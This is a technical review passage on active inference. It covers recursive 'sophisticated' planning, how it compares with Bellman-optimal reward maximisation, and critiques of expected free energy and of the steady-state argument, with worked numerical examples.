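As the heating controller example showed, a fixed sequence cannot make a later action depend on what the agent observes. Suppose the cue in the T-shaped maze described earlier is right 95% of the time. A rat that follows either "cue, then left" or "cue, then right" would find the reward half the time, while a rat that visits the cue and goes where it points would find it 95% of the time. The standard agent may still visit the cue for its information, but its score doesn't include how useful that information will be.

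Friston and colleagues address this in *Sophisticated Inference* by defining G recursively:

G(now) = risk + ambiguity of the next step + average G of the steps after it

For each action, the agent considers the outcomes that might follow, updates its beliefs as if it had seen each one, and scores the actions it could take next. It then averages these scores, weighting outcomes and later actions by their probabilities. This method is called "sophisticated", a term from economics for having beliefs about beliefs. In the simulation, the agent limits its search by dropping any branch whose probability falls below 1/16, which is risky where a rare outcome could be disastrous.

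In the T-maze simulations, the rat had two moves in each of 32 trials, and after the first few trials the reward was always on the left. A recursive agent planning two moves ahead visited the cue until trial 16, then went straight to the reward. An agent planning one move ahead did better on this measure, switching at trial 10. When visiting the cue carried a small penalty, the two-move agent still visited it and switched at trial 12, but the one-move agent stayed in the centre and never collected a reward.

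These runs show the value of looking past a bad immediate outcome, but they don't isolate the value of recursion, because the two agents also differed in how far ahead they planned. A fairer test would compare the recursive agent with a standard one that scores fixed sequences of two moves.

In a navigation test in the 8×8 maze, the rat knew which squares gave shocks. It got stuck behind a barrier near its target when it planned one or three moves ahead, but when it planned four moves ahead it took the shortest route, even where that led away from the target. When the rat also had to learn the shock locations, it could plan and follow the shortest path within four attempts of eight moves each.

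### Comparison with reward maximisation

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* compares the standard and recursive schemes mathematically, using Bellman optimality as the benchmark. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman optimal if no other rule gives a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. Backward induction finds such a rule by working out the best final action for every possible state, then using those answers to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

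The comparison assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers states exactly. It also considers the extreme case in which preferences put all their probability on the states with the highest reward. Under these conditions, the standard scheme is Bellman optimal only when it plans a single step ahead. The recursive scheme is optimal over any finite horizon because it reduces to backward induction. If several actions yield equal reward, it picks those that keep the most options open.

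The standard scheme can miss the best action because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a "safe" action leads to a reward 60% of the time, whatever the agent does next. A "fork" action leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, and the agent can see which room it is in. The reward is on the left in one room and on the right in the other. The fixed sequences "fork, left" and "fork, right" each succeed half the time, so the standard agent chooses the safe action. A recursive agent takes into account that it can choose a direction after seeing the room, so it takes the fork and always gets the reward. Replanning at every step does not help the standard agent, because it never takes the fork and so never reaches a room where it could revise its plan.

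Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues predict from this that the recursive scheme will do far better on most reward-maximising tasks. They offer proofs but no new simulations. They note that performance will depend on how accurately the agent infers states, and that the published recursive scheme generally doesn't infer them exactly, to save computation. The original paper describes its belief updates as exact because it drops the mean-field approximation. But the theorem also requires the agent to assume that it will take the best action at each later step, whereas the original scheme uses a softmax to average over some later actions and prunes the rest.

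Later work keeps the recursion and looks for more efficient ways to compute it. In *On efficient computation in active inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) plan backwards from the final time step and report that this reduces computation by orders of magnitude. In a fully observed world with 64 states, four actions and ten steps, backward induction evaluates 2,560 combinations of state, action and time step, while an exhaustive search would evaluate more than a million action sequences. The method also works when the designer specifies only the final goal state, and Paul and colleagues tested it on grid-world tasks.

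*Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) develops a different planner and relates it to sophisticated inference through the recursive form of G. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the recursion to cooperating agents. Its search tree alternates between the two agents' actions and includes the outcomes each might observe, so it has more branches to search at every step.

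## Judging the claim that this describes a whole agent

Da Costa and colleagues present perception, planning, action, learning and structure learning as parts of one scheme, and say they derive "the entire process theory from first principles". The scheme is therefore supposed to cover everything an agent does and to follow from general facts about things that persist.

The journal version claims less coverage than the March 2020 preprint. It adds a passage saying that active inference "is not meant to replace any of the existing models" and that researchers should use it to bring out the assumptions of more specific models, such as the drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision. The preprint claims that the most likely actions of a persisting system minimise expected free energy, to which the journal version adds "or a variant thereof". Both versions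 name models that the theory does not yet accommodate, including Boltzmann machines, which are networks of units that switch on and off at random.

The theory's breadth also makes it hard to test. In the caption to a figure on surprise, Da Costa and colleagues note that any scheme that optimises something can be recast as minimising surprise, if one calls the optimal values the agent's preferences. This would include both a chess program and a gambler. An experiment can only provide evidence against a narrower claim, such as that an agent has a particular set of preferences or uses G to score plans.

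### From persistence to preferences

The first-principles argument requires the system to have a steady state, a probability distribution to which it returns after a disturbance. The system must also have a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which everything inside it interacts with everything outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which carry outside influences in, and active states, which carry inside influences out. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the blanket of a bacillus consists of its cell membrane and the protein filaments of its internal skeleton.

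They conclude from these conditions that one can describe the internal states as encoding beliefs about the external ones. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, later examined when the internal states of such a system appear to infer external states. The result concerns how an observer may describe the system and doesn't require any calculation inside it.

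The synthesis then identifies the steady state with the agent's preferences. On this definition, a room whose broken heater always brings it back to 15 degrees "prefers" 15 degrees. A system always satisfies such preferences, because they are defined as whatever it settles into. But a designer writes a program's C array in advance, and the agent may well fail to satisfy it. A further argument is needed to show that an agent built with C and G will end up where C specifies.

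### The steady-state lemma

An appendix to the March preprint offers such an argument. Da Costa and colleagues define β, the weight on ambiguity in a plan's score, as

β = E[−ln Q(π | s)] / E[−ln P(o | s)]

The top line measures how uncertain the plan remains once the final state is known. The bottom line is the average ambiguity. (These formulas leave out learning about A.) Multiplying the average ambiguity by β therefore turns it into uncertainty about the plan. Adding the average risk and applying Bayes' rule gives

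E[G] = E[−ln Q(π)] + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)]

The average score equals the average surprise of the plans exactly when the predicted states, averaged over plans, match the preferred ones. The algebra is correct, but the preprint's conclusion that an agent choosing plans by the softmax of −G will reach its preferences doesn't follow, because the lemma constrains only a single average while the softmax rule fixes the probability of every plan.

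The two-plan example from the discussion of risk and ambiguity shows the gap. The agent wants to be in state 1 with probability 0.55, which it would achieve by following plan 1 with probability 0.5625. The lemma's formula then gives a β of about 0.61.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of plan | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | |
| Surprise of plan | 0.575 | 0.827 | 0.685 |
| G with β = 0.61 | 0.694 | 0.674 | 0.685 |

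The averages agree, as the lemma requires. But the plan with the worse score is more probable, which cannot happen under a softmax of −G.

Under the softmax rule, the surprise of a plan is G + ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−G) over all plans. Substituting this into the lemma leaves a divergence of −ln Z from the preferences, so the agent meets its preferences only if Z equals one, which the rule does not ensure. In the example, solving for β and the softmax together gives Z = 0.994, and the agent reaches state 1 with probability 0.494.

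| How the agent chooses | Probability of state 1 |
|---|---|
| Preferred value | 0.55 |
| Softmax, β = 0 | 0.532 |
| Softmax, β from the lemma | 0.494 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.473 |
| Always the best-scoring plan, β = 1 | 0.100 |

No weight of zero or more gets the agent to 0.55. The shortfall is small under the softmax, but the agent in the synthesis then takes the most probable action. If the two plans start with different actions, it will always follow plan 2 and end up in state 1 10% of the time.

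Setting β to one needs a separate argument. Da Costa and colleagues argue from physics that the most likely trajectories of a steady-state system with a Markov blanket are those that minimise expected free energy. They also point out that knowing where a mouse is does not reveal how it got there, which is a good reason to think β is above zero. But β equals one only if the final state leaves exactly as much uncertainty about the route as about the next observation, and it is hard to see why that should hold for every creature and task.

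The preprint also describes the physical argument as turning the lemma on its head, because the argument assumes a steady state and then characterises the behaviour. An observer could use the argument to describe an animal that already keeps itself alive, but it gives a programmer no guarantee that an agent following the rule will reach the preferences in C. The main text of the journal version keeps the softmax rule and still presents it as a consequence of the agent working towards its preferred states.

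### Whether curiosity follows from free energy

Much of G's appeal is that it seems to make agents curious without anyone adding curiosity by hand. The usual argument is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore choose plans with low expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept this reasoning but deny that it leads to G.

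They ask what the variational free energy F would look like if one extended it to outcomes the agent has not yet seen. They argue that the extension should still compare the agent's belief after an outcome with its model, and should still be an upper bound on surprise. They propose the "free energy of the future":

Free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P(o, s)]

G = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s)]

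Here P includes the agent's preferences. The only difference is that the first formula uses the belief the agent will hold after seeing the outcome, while G uses the belief it holds beforehand. Subtracting one from the other leaves the expected information gain, so

G = free energy of the future − information gain

An agent might not know whether a reward is on the left or the right. It can look at a clear sign that points to the reward, a blurred sign that seems to point left or right at random, or a blank wall. It has no preference about where it looks or where the reward is, so it also prefers the three possible readings (left, right and blank) equally.

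| Where the agent looks | Information gain | Free energy of the future | G, risk over states | G, risk over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 0.693 | 1.792 | 1.099 | 0.405 |
| Blurred sign | 0 | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.099 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

An agent that minimises the free energy of the future looks at the wall, because nothing there can surprise it. Millidge and colleagues emphasise this result, that extending F into the future discourages exploration. The penalty on exploration depends on how one writes the preferences. If they apply to outcomes and inference is exact, the free energy of the future reduces to expected surprise, and the agent is indifferent between all three options, so it still has no reason to favour the clear sign.

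The last two columns also show a problem with G. The agent chooses the clear sign when G uses risk over outcomes, but the clear sign and the wall have the same G when it uses risk over states, as in Da Costa and colleagues' main definition. Under that definition, the agent avoids noise but does not prefer information about the hidden state to a perfectly predictable alternative.

Millidge and colleagues also show that G generally fails as an upper bound on expected surprise. Because G subtracts information gain, it usually lies below the expected surprise, and lowering it can widen the gap. They conclude that G contains the exploratory term because it was defined that way. They don't object to using G, and they allow that their conclusions might differ in continuous time, where the theory began. In a footnote, they say the steady-state argument just replaces the need to justify G with the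 need to justify the weighted score from which it derives G.

Kenny reaches a similar conclusion from the approximations in the standard derivation. One treats beliefs about future states as unaffected by future outcomes. The other replaces the model's joint distribution with the agent's belief about states given outcomes, multiplied by the preferred distribution over outcomes. Together they make states and outcomes independent, so outcomes carry no information about states and the information gain should be zero. Without the approximations, Kenny obtains risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is the same quantity as the free energy of the future.

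### Alternatives and replies

Both critiques include a replacement for expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues propose the "free energy of the expected future", the KL divergence between the agent's predicted and preferred joint distributions over states and outcomes. Kenny builds a discrete agent that uses a divergence of the same form for both perception and action. Standard mean-field updates can minimise this divergence, with a guarantee that no step increases it. Kenny argues that no definition of expected free energy allows the same guarantee.

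These replacements have a clearer rationale than G, but they lose something useful. If the predicted and desired distributions use the same A, the divergence reduces to risk over states, which is the case β = 0 in the preprint. The agent in the two-plan example would then choose plan 1. If preferences apply to outcomes, the divergence reduces to risk over outcomes. The clear and blurred signs then both score 0.405, so the agent is as willing to look at one as the other. Millidge and colleagues present the extra attraction to uncertain outcomes as a further exploratory drive, but here it cancels the advantage of the clear sign. Kenny treats whether an additional entropy term would help in practice as a question for experiments.

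Other researchers have tried to recover G's behaviour from variational inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning* (2025) treats planning as an inference problem. The resulting plans are chosen both to reach goals and to gain information, and a complexity term accounts for limited computing resources. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) proves that a planning objective of this kind can be written as the model's ordinary variational free energy plus entropy terms. At each step, these terms add the uncertainty of outcomes given states and parameters, and subtract the uncertainty of the next state given the last state and action.

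This partly answers Millidge and colleagues by showing that one variational objective can produce information-seeking plans, so the agent does not need separate principles for perception and planning. But the added uncertainty of outcomes is essentially the ambiguity term, and it comes from adjusting the generative model, so someone still has to explain why an agent should have the adjusted model rather than the original.

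Another difficulty is where preferences belong. If they are part of the generative model, preferences over outcomes must be ones that some preferences over states could produce through A. In the two-plan example, outcome 1 has probability 0.5 in one state and 0.9 in the other. Every mixture of the states gives it a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, so no preference over states corresponds to wanting outcome 1 with probability 0.95. A designer can still put 0.95 into C and score plans by risk over outcomes, but then the different ways of writing G are different objectives rather than rearrangements of one formula.

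Millidge and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving the agent two models, an accurate one for prediction and a temporary copy biased towards its goals. They point out that it is hard to see how an agent with only the biased model could predict accurately enough to plan.

### Evidence from behaviour and the brain

Even if the derivation of G fails, the process theory could still describe brains correctly. Da Costa and colleagues claim only "a degree of face validity" for it, meaning that simulated signals look like recorded ones. For example, the simulations reproduce the brain's response to an odd sound in a regular series and the shift of dopamine responses from a reward to the cue that predicts it. This is a modest test, since a rival theory might produce the same curves.

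Their survey of applications includes some comparisons with alternatives. One row reports evidence that people's choices fit surprise minimisation better than utility maximisation, and another reports that active inference compares favourably with reinforcement learning in the video game *Doom*. The first concerns a choice rule and the second concerns performance on one task, and neither tests whether the same model accounts for a person's perception, learning and planning together.

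Da Costa and his co-authors describe a stronger test. Researchers would first compare candidate generative models by how well they explain someone's choices. They would then use the best model to simulate brain activity under different approximations to the free energy, check the results against recordings, and compare the theory's explanatory power with that of its rivals.

The first step is difficult because different objectives can produce the same choices. In the two-plan example, an agent that scores plans by G, assigns state 1 a preferred probability of 0.55 and samples plans from the softmax chooses plan 2 on 53.3% of trials. An agent that ignores ambiguity and assigns state 1 a preferred probability of 0.458 chooses plan 2 equally often. An experimenter who saw only these choices could not tell whether an agent was avoiding ambiguity or preferred state 2.

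An experimenter could separate the two agents by adding a second condition in which the outcomes in state 1 are as predictable as those in state 2 and the preferences stay the same. The G-minimising agent would then choose plan 1 on 54.0% of trials, up from 46.7%, while the other agent's choices would not change. A convincing test of G therefore has to vary ambiguity separately from reward. Showing that a model with adjustable preferences fits one set of choices would be much weaker evidence.

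### What the agent has to be given

The scheme also assumes some parts of the agent without explaining them, starting with its innate preferences. Da Costa and colleagues keep experience from changing these preferences by giving them infinite precision, as if the agent had already counted infinitely many examples and one more would make no difference.

Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Suppose the heating controller stored its preference for warm readings as counts of 9 and 1, and updated them the way it learns A. After 30 cold readings the counts would be 9 and 31, so its preference for warmth would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.225, and it would now prefer cold readings. Fixing the preferences prevents this, but then the theory's account of learning doesn't explain where basic goals come from. The preprint's appendix gives counting rules for B and D but none for C.

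Fixed preferences also fit awkwardly with the steady-state argument, which implies that a controller that is always in a cold room prefers the cold. With fixed preferences, an agent can want something it never gets, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "want". But fixed preferences may still be too rigid for real bodies. During a fever, the body keeps its temperature above 37 degrees, so a realistic model would need preferences that depend on context.

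The agent's set of states also comes mostly from outside, since model expansion and reduction need an existing model to work on. Da Costa and colleagues call finding the right generative model the key challenge for active inference. They suggest that evolution solved it by selecting creatures with good models of their sensory data, and that studying how this happened could lead to better methods of structure learning. They accept that researchers can specify models by hand for simple tasks, but say that explaining an animal's behaviour in a real environment will require a general method.
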